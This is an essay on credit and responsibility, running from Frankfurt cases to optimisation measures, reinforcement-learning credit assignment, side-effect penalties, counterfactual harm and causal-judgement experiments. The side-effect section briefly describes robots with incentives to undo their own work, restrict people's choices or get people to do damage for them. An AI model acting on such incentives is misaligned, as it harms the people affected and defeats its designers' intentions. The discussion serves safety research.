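Frankfurt's critics include people on both sides of the debate about determinism. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends the view that determinism and responsibility are compatible, but holds that stories like the one about Black should not change the mind of anyone who already believes responsibility requires alternatives.

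A common reply is that Jones still has a small alternative. Black can act in time only if he detects some sign of what Jones is about to decide, such as a hesitation or a change in his brain. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes the "flicker of freedom" response, which says that giving such a sign is something Jones does and could have avoided. So it was at least up to him whether he gave the sign that would bring Black in.

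The strength of this reply depends on what the sign is. If Black waits until Jones has begun to choose the other option, then Jones could have begun to choose it, which is a substantial alternative. If the sign is an involuntary twitch, it is hard to see why the possibility of a different twitch would make Jones responsible. A defender of Frankfurt should therefore choose an involuntary sign, but then we need to know how reliably it indicates what Jones will choose.

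This leads to a dilemma that philosophers usually credit to Robert Kane and David Widerker. Suppose Black wants Jones to choose A, and Jones's face twitches before he does so. If the twitch guarantees the choice, then something settled the choice before Jones made it. People who think determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that Jones is responsible, so the story can't persuade them. If the twitch only makes the choice likely, Jones can twitch and then choose B while Black stands by, so he had an alternative after all. A good track record doesn't show that the twitch guarantees the choice, because a sign that is right 97% of the time has about a 5% chance of being right a hundred times in a row.

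Frankfurt partly anticipated this in a footnote, which gives the twitch as an example. He says that making a decision takes time, and that on any plausible view its earlier phases cause its later ones. Those earlier phases need not be determined by anything before them, so the story doesn't require the whole world to be deterministic. But a critic can reply that if the twitch guarantees the decision, any freedom Jones had must have come before the twitch. The dilemma remains a serious problem for anyone hoping to use the Jones case to convince people who believe that free decisions are undetermined.

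The dilemma is much less of a problem for outcomes, because a backup can wait until after the person has acted. Ralph can see whether Betty detonates her explosives, and if she doesn't, he still has time to detonate his own. He therefore doesn't have to predict her decision, and we don't have to assume that anything determined it. She also had a real alternative, since she could have refused to push the plunger, although refusing would not have saved the base. Avalanche is therefore a counterexample to van Inwagen's principle that avoids the dilemma, provided we accept that she is responsible for the base's destruction.

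Van Inwagen's defenders can reject that verdict by saying that Betty is responsible for destroying the base *with her avalanche*, which she could have avoided, but not for the fact that some avalanche destroyed it. This position is consistent, and it gives Ruth credit for bringing her ship in but not for the fact that it arrived. But by similar reasoning, each of the president's two assassins is responsible for firing a fatal bullet, and nobody is responsible for the president's death.

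### Would Jones still be acting if Black stepped in?

Frankfurt says that Jones performs the same action whether or not Black intervenes. A recent argument about manipulation gives a reason to doubt this. Buckareff discusses Christopher Peacocke's example of a neurophysiologist who reads a person's intentions and decides to produce exactly the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. The person's body moves as he intended, but whether it does is up to the neurophysiologist. Many philosophers conclude that the person isn't acting intentionally. Buckareff extends this to scientists who control someone's deliberation, and to an implanted fail-safe device that puts its designer's intentions into effect.

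He is criticizing a different argument, Derk Pereboom's, that determinism removes responsibility just as manipulation does. But if his criticism is right, Black faces a similar difficulty. If Black took over Jones's brain, Jones's body would make the movements, but Jones would not be doing anything intentionally. So Jones had an alternative to performing the action, which was not to act at all. If Black used a threat instead, Jones would still be acting, but he could defy the threat. Frankfurt needs a method that Jones can't resist and that still leaves him acting. Hypnosis might qualify, if an irresistible urge can still lead to an intentional act.

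Buckareff makes an exception for a device that only does the work of damaged brain tissue and helps a person make his own decisions. This exception doesn't cover Black, who would be imposing a decision of his own. But the objection fails against the cases about outcomes. Even if Jack's device had turned Sam into a puppet, the mayor would still have died. Ralph would never have interfered with Betty's brain or body. The relief pilot wouldn't have interfered with Ruth's either, unless he had to take the helm from her.

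### Failing to do what one could not have done

John's case on the beach seems to show that nobody is responsible for failing to do something impossible. If so, it is puzzling that Matthew gets credit for a rescue he could not have avoided. Fischer reports Frankfurt's reply, which changes the reason John couldn't help. In Frankfurt's version, there are no sharks, but if John had even considered saving the child, an irresistible desire to do something else would have driven the thought from his mind. He never considers it and walks on. Frankfurt thinks John in this case is as responsible for failing to save the child as Matthew is for saving the child he rescued.

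Alison McIntyre found the same contrast in two cases about a forest ranger who decides not to light a backfire, a small fire that would burn the timber in a forest fire's path. In the first, the fuel tank has leaked and the matches are wet, so trying would have failed, though the ranger doesn't know this. In the second, the fuel and matches are fine, but a neurologist would have stopped him if he had seriously considered lighting the backfire. The ranger seems responsible for failing to stop the forest fire only in the second case. McIntyre and Randolph Clarke explain the difference by asking whether he would have succeeded if he had decided to act and tried.

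*The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* uses a chain of such cases to argue against Frankfurt's original verdict. In one, the sharks are in a pen and would get out only if John tried to help. If he isn't responsible for the child's death when the sharks are loose, the pen hardly seems to matter. If he isn't responsible when they are penned in, the argument continues, he isn't responsible when an irresistible desire would have stopped him. And if a desire that played no part excuses him, guilt that played no part should deprive the rescuer in Hero of credit for saving the child.

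McIntyre and Clarke can reject the step in this argument from the penned sharks to the desire. John would have failed in the penned sharks case even if he had decided to help and tried, whereas in the desire case he would have succeeded if he had managed to decide. Fischer and Ravizza's 1992 test has more trouble with the penned sharks. The sharks' release is a triggering event that never happened, so if we exclude it, John swims to the child and saves it. The test therefore seems to imply that he is responsible for failing to save the child, even though he could not have saved it.

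But McIntyre and Clarke's question has awkward results if we extend it to outcomes that people bring about. If Betty had decided not to destroy the base and acted on that decision, an avalanche would have destroyed it anyway. Ruth's ship would still have arrived, too. Neither woman would then be responsible for the outcome, which is van Inwagen's position. Fischer wants a single condition, guidance control, for both acts and omissions, but someone who thinks that Betty is responsible and that John isn't when the sharks are penned in could treat acts and omissions differently. The production view gives a reason to do so, since Betty's explosives crushed the base, whereas John did nothing to drown the child.

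## Measuring how far effort moved the outcome

Ruth may have caused her ship's arrival and be responsible for it, but how much difference she made is a separate question. On the difference view, we answer it by subtracting one probability from another, which gave 0.88 for Ada and 0.01 for Ruth. AI researchers have proposed other measures, some for different purposes. All of them need a baseline, and if the baseline already includes a person's effort, they will all show that the effort achieved little or nothing.

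### A score in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, from 2008, Yudkowsky gave a formula for measuring steering, which he calls optimisation. We rank the possible outcomes by preference and give each a default probability, which describes what would happen without any optimisation. We then find the default probability of doing at least as well as what actually happened, and take minus its base-2 logarithm:

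bits = −log₂ P(an outcome at least this good, by default)

Each halving of the default probability adds one bit. If there are eight equally likely outcomes and you get the second best, the default probability of doing at least that well is 2/8, so you score 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0.

The pilots have only two outcomes to rank. Ada's ship would have had a 10% chance of arriving if she had done nothing, so its arrival scores −log₂ 0.10, or 3.32 bits. Ruth's ship would have had a 97% chance, so its arrival scores 0.04 bits.

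Because of the logarithm, scores for independent tasks add up. Two unguided ships like Ada's have a 1% chance of both arriving, so the two arrivals together are worth 6.64 bits, twice the score for one. But the logarithm also makes bits a poor guide to how many ships a pilot saves, which is what a shipowner should care about. If an unguided ship had a 1% chance of arriving instead of 10%, Ada's score would double, but the number of ships she saves in a hundred would rise only from 88 to 97.

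A single outcome can also score highly by luck. Someone who wins a lottery by picking one of a million numbers at random scores about 20 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* avoids this by scoring an action by the average over all the outcomes it might lead to. The lottery player's random pick then scores practically nothing, and Ada's piloting scores 0.98 × 3.32, or about 3.26 bits. Even with averaging, though, no outcome can score below zero. A pilot who deliberately wrecked every ship like Ada's would score 0, and a pilot who did nothing at the helm would average 0.10 × 3.32, or about 0.33 bits, although she had changed nothing.

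### A default that already contains the effort

Someone could instead take the default from the harbour forecast. The forecaster gave each ship a 98% chance of arriving, so each arrival scores −log₂ 0.98, or about 0.03 bits.

| Default probability taken from | Ada's arrival | Ruth's arrival |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot doing nothing | 3.32 bits | 0.04 bits |
| The forecast, which allows for her work | 0.03 bits | 0.03 bits |

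Ada loses 99% of her score, although she did the same things as before. The forecaster gave her ship a 98% chance because she would be steering, so this calculation compares two voyages that she guided. It expresses the fixed-forecast view in numbers. Ruth's score hardly changes because her ship's chances were almost the same with or without her.

A baseline can also include part of the effort. Suppose a clerk estimates Ada's default from old records of "unguided" ships, not knowing that a pilot as good as Ada steered some of them.

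| Share of the records with a pilot steering | Default chance of arrival | Ada's score in bits | Ada's credit on the difference view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 3.32 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 18.8% | 2.41 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 54% | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 89.2% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 98% | 0.03 | 0 |

A 10% error in the records lowers Ada's credit by 10% on the difference view, but it lowers her score in bits by more than a quarter.

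With finely graded outcomes, the mistake leaves the score above zero but makes it independent of skill. Suppose we rank voyages by arrival time to the second and use each pilot's own forecast as her default. However good or bad she is, half her voyages will fall in the better half of her forecast, and one in a hundred will fall in the best hundredth. The average score is then about 1.44 bits for every pilot, and differences between voyages reflect only luck.

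We can check a baseline for this fault by asking whether the figure would have been different if the person had made no effort. The forecaster would have cut the 98% to 10% if she had learned that Ada would sleep through the passage, so the 98% includes the effect of Ada's work. She would not have changed the 10%, which already describes a voyage with Ada idle.

### Knowing how an optimiser works

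Garrett Baker raised a version of this problem in response to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. He objected that if we measure optimisation by how improbable the result was, then learning how a machine works should make it less of an optimiser. A programmer who writes an optimising program knows where it will end up, so the result doesn't surprise her. Baker thought it odd that her knowledge should affect how much of an optimiser the program is.

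Another commenter replied that Baker was using the wrong probability. Yudkowsky's measure is based on how surprising the result would be if there were no optimiser, so knowing that there is one doesn't change the score. A further reply gave the example of a robot that tidies a room, where the room would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot. The robot scores 11 bits, even if everyone is certain that it will succeed. Its score would go up if we became more confident that the room would otherwise have stayed untidy.

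This answers Baker's objection as he first put it, and it also covers Ada, whose competence the forecaster already knows about. But a third commenter replied that finding the default is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and we would like a measure of optimisation to explain why. If we have to know how likely a taco is in each place before we can apply the measure, we must already have worked out most of what we wanted it to explain.

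The rejoinder is fair, and the pilot example makes the problem worse. As Yudkowsky words it, the default contains no optimisation processes at all. Taken literally, this removes the relief pilot as well as Ruth, so her ship's default falls to 10% and she scores 3.32 bits, the same as Ada. It also removes the people who built the ship and dredged the channel. Comparing the outcome with this default can show that somebody was steering, but not how much of the steering was Ruth's. To measure her share, we have to remove only Ruth, as the no-effort case does.

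The robot's defender suggested running an experiment instead of imagining the default. An experimenter would set up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without, and record what happens. This works for rooms, and in principle for harbours, but it only shows how often each outcome occurs over many trials, not what would have happened on one particular voyage.

Another weakness of the bit score is that it depends on our being somewhat ignorant about what would have happened without effort, though not on our being ignorant about Ada. Suppose we knew exactly what would have happened each morning if Ada had been idle. On most mornings her ship would certainly have run aground, so its arrival scores infinitely many bits. On the others it would certainly have been safe, so its arrival scores none. On the difference view, each morning's figure becomes 1 or 0 (or −1, if she lost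 a ship that would have been safe), and these still average 0.88.

### What the bits leave out

Some people object to Yudkowsky's measure because they expected it to reflect difficulty. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* compared a climber who can only walk uphill with one who can find the highest peak in a mountain range. The second seems more powerful, even if both reach equally improbable spots. Yudkowsky replied that difficulty depends on who is searching, and gave the example of checkers, which a recent program could play provably perfectly from the opening position. If a task that a simple procedure can solve needs no optimisation, he said, then playing checkers needs none, and the program is like water running downhill.

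He meant this as a reason to reject the premise. He thinks the program is the most powerful optimiser possible for that game, even though its play is deterministic. Both descriptions seem natural because they depend on different baselines. The program's results are a very large achievement compared with random legal moves, but no achievement compared with what we expect from a perfect program.

In a more extreme example, a machine's only goal is that a particular coin should not land heads on its next toss. It vaporises the coin, then builds a vast structure around the sun to power an endless search for evidence that the coin has somehow survived. The machine scores slightly less than 1 bit, because the coin had a slightly better than even chance of not landing heads anyway. This score correctly measures what the machine contributed to its goal, since nearly all its work was wasted. But a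 different measure is needed to count everything else the machine changed, which would matter to anyone living near the sun.

Two more objections concern the probabilities. If we count outcomes and treat them as equally likely, adding a long list of ways in which the laws of physics might have broken down makes everyone who prefers an orderly universe seem to be a superb optimiser. The commenter who pointed this out concluded that any measure has to take account of what would have happened anyway. Another reader noticed that a high score need not be evidence of an optimiser. If any optimiser in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, an outcome worth only 10 bits suggests a fluke, even though its default probability is 1 in 1,024.

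### Requirements that lead back to expected utility

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so it can give a higher score to an agent whose results are worse on average. Suppose that by default a ship is equally likely to arrive on time, arrive late or sink, and that the owner values these outcomes at 4, 3 and 0. A careful pilot always arrives late, while a reckless one arrives on time half the time and sinks the ship the other half. The careful pilot's results are worth more on average (3 compared with 2), but the careful pilot scores 0.58 bits and the reckless one averages 0.79.

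In August 2023 Matt MacDermott and a co-author looked for a better measure that used these values, which economists call utilities. They listed six formal requirements. Small changes in the probabilities or values should not make the score jump. The score should stay the same if we change the unit of the values, or if we add the same amount to all of them. A plan should score zero if it leaves the average value (the expected utility) the same as the default, and a plan with a higher expected utility should always score higher. Finally, if you toss a coin to choose between two plans, your score should be the average of theirs.

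They proved that a measure meets all six only if it is the gain in expected utility over the default, multiplied by some scaling factor. This disappointed them, because they had hoped for something as new and useful as Claude Shannon's measure of information, but the result is helpful for disputes about credit. If an arrival is worth 1 and a wreck is worth 0, the gain is 0.88 for Ada and 0.01 for Ruth, the same figures we got from the difference view at the start. The proof doesn't determine which default to use.

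Scott Garrabrant's alternative drops the last requirement and scores a plan by the smallest disturbance to the default that would have produced an expected result at least as good as the plan's. One way to measure disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. By this measure, moving a ship's chance of arrival from 10% to 98% scores 4.6 bits, and moving it from 97% to 98% scores 0.003 bits. The careful pilot now scores higher than the reckless one. The coin machine gets no credit for its structure around the sun, since a much smaller disturbance would have dealt with the coin.

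Garrabrant's measure scores only the plan as a whole. We can't break the score down by outcome, so we can't use it to work out how much credit Ada earned on a particular morning. The measure also doesn't protect against a bad baseline. If we use the 98% forecast as the default, both pilots score exactly zero.

### Credit for an action in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that were followed by high rewards. To learn efficiently, it has to work out which actions deserve the credit. A common method is to take the reward that followed an action and subtract a baseline, usually the reward the program expected before it acted.

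This baseline can reward people for being lucky. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who joins a football game with children she doesn't know. Alice plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent and scores the winning goal. Before the game, Alice would have given her team a 50% chance of winning. Measured against that estimate, the win makes everything she did look successful, including her mistakes. If the baseline includes Megan's skill, the team was already very likely to win, so Alice gets almost no credit.

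We can use this hindsight because nothing Alice did made Megan a good player. If we put Alice's play into the baseline too, we would repeat the mistake we made with the 98% forecast. Mesnard and colleagues built a test that shows the effect of this mistake. The program sees a number between −10 and 10 and has to choose the same number. It loses the square of its error, and a random amount of luck raises or lowers its reward. Afterwards it receives feedback that contains information about the number, its choice and the luck.

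Suppose the number is 3, the program chooses 3 or 5 equally often, and this time luck adds 2 to the reward. Choosing 3 gives a reward of 0 + 2 = 2, and choosing 5 gives −4 + 2 = −2.

| What the baseline takes into account | Baseline | Credit for choosing 3 | Credit for choosing 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| The number and the luck | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| The number, the luck and the choice | the reward itself | 0 | 0 |

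With the first baseline, both choices are credited with 2 points that came from luck. With the second, the credit is exactly right. With the third, the program learns nothing, because the baseline already accounts for its choice. Mesnard and colleagues compare this result to learned helplessness, since the program behaves as though chance controlled everything.

To prevent this, they trained one neural network to summarise what happened after the action, and another to predict the action from the summary. They penalised the first network whenever its summary helped the second predict the action. The summary could then include information about luck but as little as possible about the choice. This resembles the check on the harbour forecast, which tests whether the baseline would have changed if the person had acted differently.

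The method performed well when luck had a large effect on rewards, while ordinary learning got much worse. But the method did worse when luck had almost no effect than when it had more. Some information about the choice still leaked into the summary, so the program attributed to chance a result that came entirely from its own choice. When the researchers weakened the penalty, more information leaked and performance fell sharply.

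Another test used a game in which the player picks up a key for no immediate reward, collects ten apples, and then uses the key to open a door for 1 point. In one version, the apples are worth 1 point each in some rounds and 10 in others, and this variation can easily hide the effect of the door's single point on the total score. A standard method needed around three billion steps before it opened the door 80% of the time. The new method learned to do so much faster because its baseline could account for the value of the apples.

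These baselines are a poor model for praising people, for two reasons. First, *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that when the method credits a single action, it treats the program's own later actions as part of the luck. Ada's second turn would count as good fortune for her first. Second, the baseline averages over what the program *usually* does. If a program always makes the best choice, the baseline already includes the benefit of that choice, so the credit for each choice falls to zero. This does no damage in training, because credit there is meant to change behaviour and a perfect program has nothing to change. But if the harbour judged Ada by the same standard, it would subtract the 98% she usually achieves from the 98% she achieved that morning, and she would earn no credit because she is reliable.

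Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, treat the baseline as a choice. An action can be compared with a random action, with what a fixed reference program would have done, or with what the same program typically does. They train with the last baseline, which isolates whether a particular action mattered. For a dispute about what Ada contributed, a better baseline would be a reference program that leaves the helm alone.

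Li and colleagues also test whether a method can separate skill from luck. In their small example, a program's first move leads to one of two branches. Its last move determines whether it gets a reward on one branch, while a coin toss decides on the other. A program that wins on the coin-toss branch should get no credit for its last move, because that move had no effect. Li and colleagues report that no prominent earlier method got the credit fully right, and that theirs did. Their method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result.

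Designers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale. According to *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), current methods that train a model on whether its final answer is correct give every step of its reasoning the same credit. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes an alternative. Researchers can rerun the task, or use a model of the task, to estimate what would have happened if a default had replaced one action.

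Running a task again is easier than repeating a voyage, because a program's luck comes from random numbers that researchers can store and reuse. In the recent preprint *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) reran tasks in which language models answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. They changed one decision and kept the same random numbers for everything that followed. Their estimates were wrong about whether a decision helped or harmed 21.7% of the time with fresh random numbers, and 6.9% of the time with shared ones. The method depends on the search tool giving the same reply each time, whereas the tides and the passengers' reactions would vary if a voyage were repeated.

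### Which baseline to choose

Engineers faced the same choice of baseline when they tried to limit a robot's effects rather than credit it for them. A designer who asks a robot to fetch something doesn't want it to break a vase on the way, and can't list everything else it should leave alone. One solution is to penalise the robot for any difference between the world it leaves behind and some baseline. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind compared several baselines and found that each gave the robot an incentive to do something its designer wouldn't want.

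The simplest baseline is the **starting state**, the world as it was before the robot began. But the world also changes on its own, so a robot in a sushi restaurant that must leave everything as it found it has a reason to take a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. Using the starting state to measure credit gives people too much of it. Both ships began the morning at sea, so each pilot would get credit for the whole journey into port, including what the tide and the engine did. Even a pilot who slept while her relief brought the ship in would get credit for the whole journey.

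**Doing nothing throughout** avoids this, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it can give a robot a reason to undo its own work. Suppose the robot's task is to lift a vase off a belt before it falls and smashes. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have smashed, so the unbroken vase counts as a side effect and is penalized. Once the robot has its reward for the rescue, it can avoid the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

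This baseline also makes the robot answerable for how other people react to it. If the robot moves a vase and somebody then decides to smash it, the robot is penalised because the vase would have survived had the robot stayed still. This gives the robot a reason to restrict what people can do. But if its designer never penalises it for what people choose to do, it can avoid penalties by getting people to do the damage for it.

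A designer can instead compare each action with **doing nothing at this step**. The rescued vase is then part of the baseline, so the robot has no reason to put it back, but so is any danger the robot has created. Suppose the robot opens the front door to go out, and the wind will knock over a vase unless it shuts the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so walking away is no worse than the baseline. In disputes about credit, this baseline favours people who avert dangers they created. If Ada carelessly steered towards a mudbank and turned away at the last moment, she would get credit for saving the ship.

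Judging one step at a time also requires a decision about what happens afterwards. Suppose the channel has two bends, and the ship runs aground if Ada misses either turn. If we remove one turn and let her carry on as usual, the ship is wrecked whichever turn we remove. Each turn then gets full credit for saving the ship, so the same rescue is counted twice. If we suppose instead that she does nothing after the turn being judged, the first turn earns no credit, because the ship would still run aground at the second bend, and the second turn earns all of it.

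With a **typical substitute** as the baseline, Ada gets credit for only the 0.02 she adds over the average pilot. Ruth also gets 0.02, twice what she gets when the baseline is doing nothing, because her relief pilot is slightly better than average. But this baseline gives no credit for a skill that everyone in the profession shares. In a harbour where all the pilots are equally good, none of them gets any credit, although most ships would run onto the mudbanks without them.

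Yudkowsky thinks a similar baseline explains why some people said AI had made no progress. They took ordinary human intelligence for granted and counted only what went beyond it, so they saw no progress in a machine that had improved a great deal but was still less intelligent than "the village idiot".

| Baseline | Ada's credit | Ruth's credit | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.98 | 0.98 | Includes changes that would have happened anyway |
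| Doing nothing throughout | 0.88 | 0.01 | Includes other people's reactions, and leaves out whatever a backup would have done |
| Doing nothing at this step | depends on the step | depends on the step | Ignores who created the situation |
| Typical substitute | 0.02 | 0.02 | Gives nothing for skills that others share |
| Forecast | 0 | 0 | Already includes the effort |

Doing nothing throughout is the right baseline for testing the claim that a person's whole effort made no difference. The other baselines are better suited to decisions such as whom to hire or which habit to correct. Only the forecast is useless as a measure of contribution, because it already assumes that people will do their best, so nobody can do better than it predicts.

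Designers who change how they measure side effects still have to choose a baseline. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues proposed rewarding a robot for keeping future tasks possible, so breaking a vase would count against it because nobody could use the vase again. They still needed a baseline, because without one the robot would have a reason to stop people from eating sushi that a future task might require.

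### Harm and benefit hidden in the same average

Even with the right baseline, a single figure for the difference someone made can leave out harm they caused. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment 80% of patients survive, so on the difference view each adds 0.30 to the probability of survival.

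Doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived. Richens and colleagues capture this by comparing each patient's actual result with what would have happened to that patient under a default action. *Harm* is the average amount by which patients end up worse off than under the default, and *benefit* is the average amount by which they end up better off. Each average includes all patients, counting those without that harm or benefit as zero.

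| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would have died, but survives | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Would have survived, but dies | 0 | 0.10 |
| Benefit minus harm | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Benefit minus harm always equals the difference in expected utility, so the new measure splits the old one into benefit and harm. The same split applies to the pilots. Ruth's 0.01 could mean that in a hundred voyages she saves one ship and loses none, or that she saves three and loses two that would have been safe without her, and the difference would matter to her employer.

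Survival rates can't show how far effort moved the outcome, for the same reason that they can't distinguish the two treatments. That requires knowing how the treatment or the pilot works. Richens and colleagues prove that this is a serious limitation for AI systems. If a system pursues any goal that depends only on its action and the results, and not on what would have happened otherwise, then under fairly weak assumptions, circumstances can change so that it will choose a needlessly harmful action, even after retraining.

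In one example, Alice has put $80 into shares and expects to get back $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply her investment by up to 20, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that only maximises her expected return multiplies the investment by 20, and any loss with it. A risk-averse assistant never chooses the certain $10, and may cancel the investment, because it treats market fluctuations as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant never reduces Alice's expected return. It compares each option with leaving her investment alone, so it doesn't count losses she would have suffered anyway.

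A more practical example uses trial data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The dose that reduces symptoms most on average also makes some patients worse than they would have been without it. In the researchers' model, a somewhat lower dose avoids 90% of this harm and gives up only 2% of the average improvement.

The amount of harm measured still depends on the default chosen for comparison. Richens and colleagues suggest comparing a new drug with a placebo, but comparing a negligent doctor with standard medical practice. Suppose that standard practice saves 95% of patients with the disease in their example, and a doctor gives treatment 1 instead. He harms nobody compared with no treatment, but compared with standard practice, between 15 and 20 of every hundred patients die who would have lived. The doctor's duty to provide standard care is a reason to use the second comparison.

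Backups make harm as hard to measure as credit. Compared with doing nothing, the trainee assassin did no harm, because his supervisor would have fired instead. Richens and colleagues recognise that cases like this have troubled theories of causation, and they offer a more elaborate version of their measure that follows particular causal paths. Beckers, Halpern and Hana Chockler later proposed a rival definition based on Halpern's account of causation. In simple cases, an action is harmful on their definition if it leaves someone below a default level of well-being and the alternatives would have left them better off. Richens and colleagues object that this definition sometimes finds harm where there is none, and that it is too hard to compute for models like the one they used for drug doses. But it handles the assassin better, because his shot still counts as the cause of death under a theory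 of causation that can handle backups. Like the measure from Richens and colleagues, it needs a default, but its default is a level of well-being rather than an action.

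## How people judge effort, causes and control

Defenders of the production view and the difference view both rely on examples whose verdicts seem obvious, such as Suzy breaking the bottle while Billy does nothing. Psychologists have tested how people judge such examples. Their results can show whether a verdict is as widely shared as a philosopher assumes, and which facts people use to reach it. They can't settle which view is right, since most people could be mistaken about what earns credit.

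### Colliding balls

In *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (2021), Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues showed people short animations of billiard balls. In the simplest ones, ball A hits ball B, and B either goes through a gate or misses it. In a preliminary study with 18 clips, 41 people rated how far A had caused B to go through the gate or prevented it from doing so. Another 41 rated how sure they were that B would have gone through without A. The surer the second group was that the result would have been different without A, the more strongly the first group rated A as its cause. The two groups' average answers correlated at 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match.

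The collisions differed from clip to clip, so people might still have been judging only what they saw. Gerstenberg and colleagues therefore made pairs of clips that showed exactly the same ball movements. In one pair, A knocks B through the gate, and the only difference is the position of a brick that neither ball touches. In one clip the brick would have blocked B's original path, and in the other B would have gone in without A's help. Another pair used a teleporter that, if switched on, would have carried B to the gate.

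The 82 people in this experiment gave A much higher ratings when B would otherwise have missed. Whether B went through the middle of the gate or barely got through made little or no difference. Judgments about causes and answers about alternatives correlated at 0.99 among people who answered the questions about alternatives first, and at 0.92 among those who judged causes first. The lower figure is better evidence, because nobody had yet prompted these people to think about alternatives or shown them what happened with A removed.

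Eye movements also suggest that people imagine alternatives without prompting. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) reviews an experiment that tracked where people looked before the balls collided. When they had to judge causation, about a quarter of their rapid eye movements ended near the path B would have taken without A. When they only had to judge where B ended up, 8% did.

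### Whether and how

The counterfactual simulation model reproduces these judgements with software like the physics engine in a video game. It removes A, lets B roll on and records where B goes. To represent people's uncertainty about B's path, the model changes B's direction slightly at random at each step and repeats the run 1,000 times. In one clip, B went through the gate in 572 runs, so the estimated probability that B would have gone in without A is about 57%.

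Removing a ball isn't enough to explain judgements about clips with two possible causes. In the next experiment, 41 people watched 32 clips and rated how responsible balls A and B each were for a third ball, E, going through the gate or missing it. The best version of the model used three tests:

- **Whether:** if we remove the ball, does E's result change?
- **How:** if we shift the ball's starting position slightly, does E arrive at a slightly different time or place?
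- **Sufficient:** if we remove the other ball, does this one still make the difference?

On a scale from 0 to 100, the predicted rating is 11.0 + 29.0 × whether + 25.3 × how + 32.0 × sufficient. "How" is either 0 or 1, while "whether" and "sufficient" are probabilities. The model scales down everything after the 11.0 if removing the ball might not have changed anything at all, even the exact time of E's arrival. We can use the published figures to calculate the model's predictions for the familiar problem cases.

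| Clip | Ball judged | Whether | How | Sufficient | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption: A knocks E in just before B would have | A | 0.23 | 1 | 1 | 75 |
| The same clip | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Overdetermination: A and B hit E together, and either was enough | A | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 68 |
| Joint causation: A and B hit E together, and both were needed | A | 0.88 | 1 | 0.12 | 66 |
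| Double prevention: B knocks away a ball that would have stopped E | B | 0.79 | 0 | 0 | 32 |

Predictions from the "whether" test alone correlated with people's ratings at 0.61. Adding the "how" test raised the correlation to 0.82, and adding the "sufficient" test raised it to 0.87. A rival model, based on ten visible features such as speed and contact, reached 0.77.

The "whether" test is close to the difference view, and the "how" test is close to the production view. People differed in how much weight they gave each. In the double prevention clip, some rated B near zero and others rated it highly. So people who agree about everything that happened could still give very different amounts of credit to Omar, who towed a drifting barge out of the path of Ada's ship.

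The two tests may also explain which words people choose. Gerstenberg and Aaron Beller propose that something "caused" an outcome if it passes both tests, "enabled" it if it passes the "whether" test, and "affected" it if it passes either, and that people choose the most informative word that applies. On this account, Omar enabled the ship's arrival, but Ruth only affected her ship's arrival, because a relief pilot would have taken over. "Affected" seems too weak for someone who steered the ship into port.

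### A rival cause and an outcome already on its way

The same problem arises for the model in the preemption clip, which resembles Ruth's case. Almost everyone gave a rating close to 100 to the ball that knocked E in and zero to the backup ball behind it. The model predicts only 75 for the first ball because the backup lowers its "whether" score. Viewers deducted nothing for the backup, as a defender of the production view would expect.

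Yet in the experiment with the brick, people gave ball A little credit when ball B would have gone in anyway. B was already heading for the gate in those clips, whereas in the preemption clip E was standing still and only another ball could have moved it. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that people may ignore a rival cause that never got to act, but still consider possible obstacles. The brick made no difference to what happened but still affected people's ratings, so they can't be ignoring everything that made no difference.

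If this suggestion is right, people would give Ruth full credit for her ship's arrival, but little to a pilot whose ship would have drifted safely into port with nobody steering, even if that pilot had added the same 0.01. The fact that an outcome would have happened anyway would then reduce someone's credit if nobody had needed to act, but not if somebody else would have had to bring it about.

Other evidence makes this less certain. Gerstenberg and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Chang in which a toy train knocks down a house of cards. Someone either pushes the train or opens a gate to let it through, and sometimes a second train is approaching from the other side. People rated the person's action as more of a cause when the house would have stayed up without that action, so a backup did reduce credit in this study. It made no difference whether the person pushed the train or opened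 the gate, which is hard to reconcile with the production view.

### Effort and intention

People also consider what someone was trying to do. Gerstenberg's review describes animations in which a red figure has to reach a star before time runs out, and only a blue figure can move the blocks in the way. Separate groups judged whether red would have succeeded alone, what blue intended, how much effort blue made, and how responsible blue was for the result.

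In two of the clips, red and blue made the same moves and red reached the star. People held blue much less responsible for red's success when a gap in the wall would have let red through without help, and even less responsible when blue seemed to be trying to get in the way. In another clip, a block was already in red's way, so red would have failed even without blue. People still held blue partly responsible for the failure because blue had wanted it.

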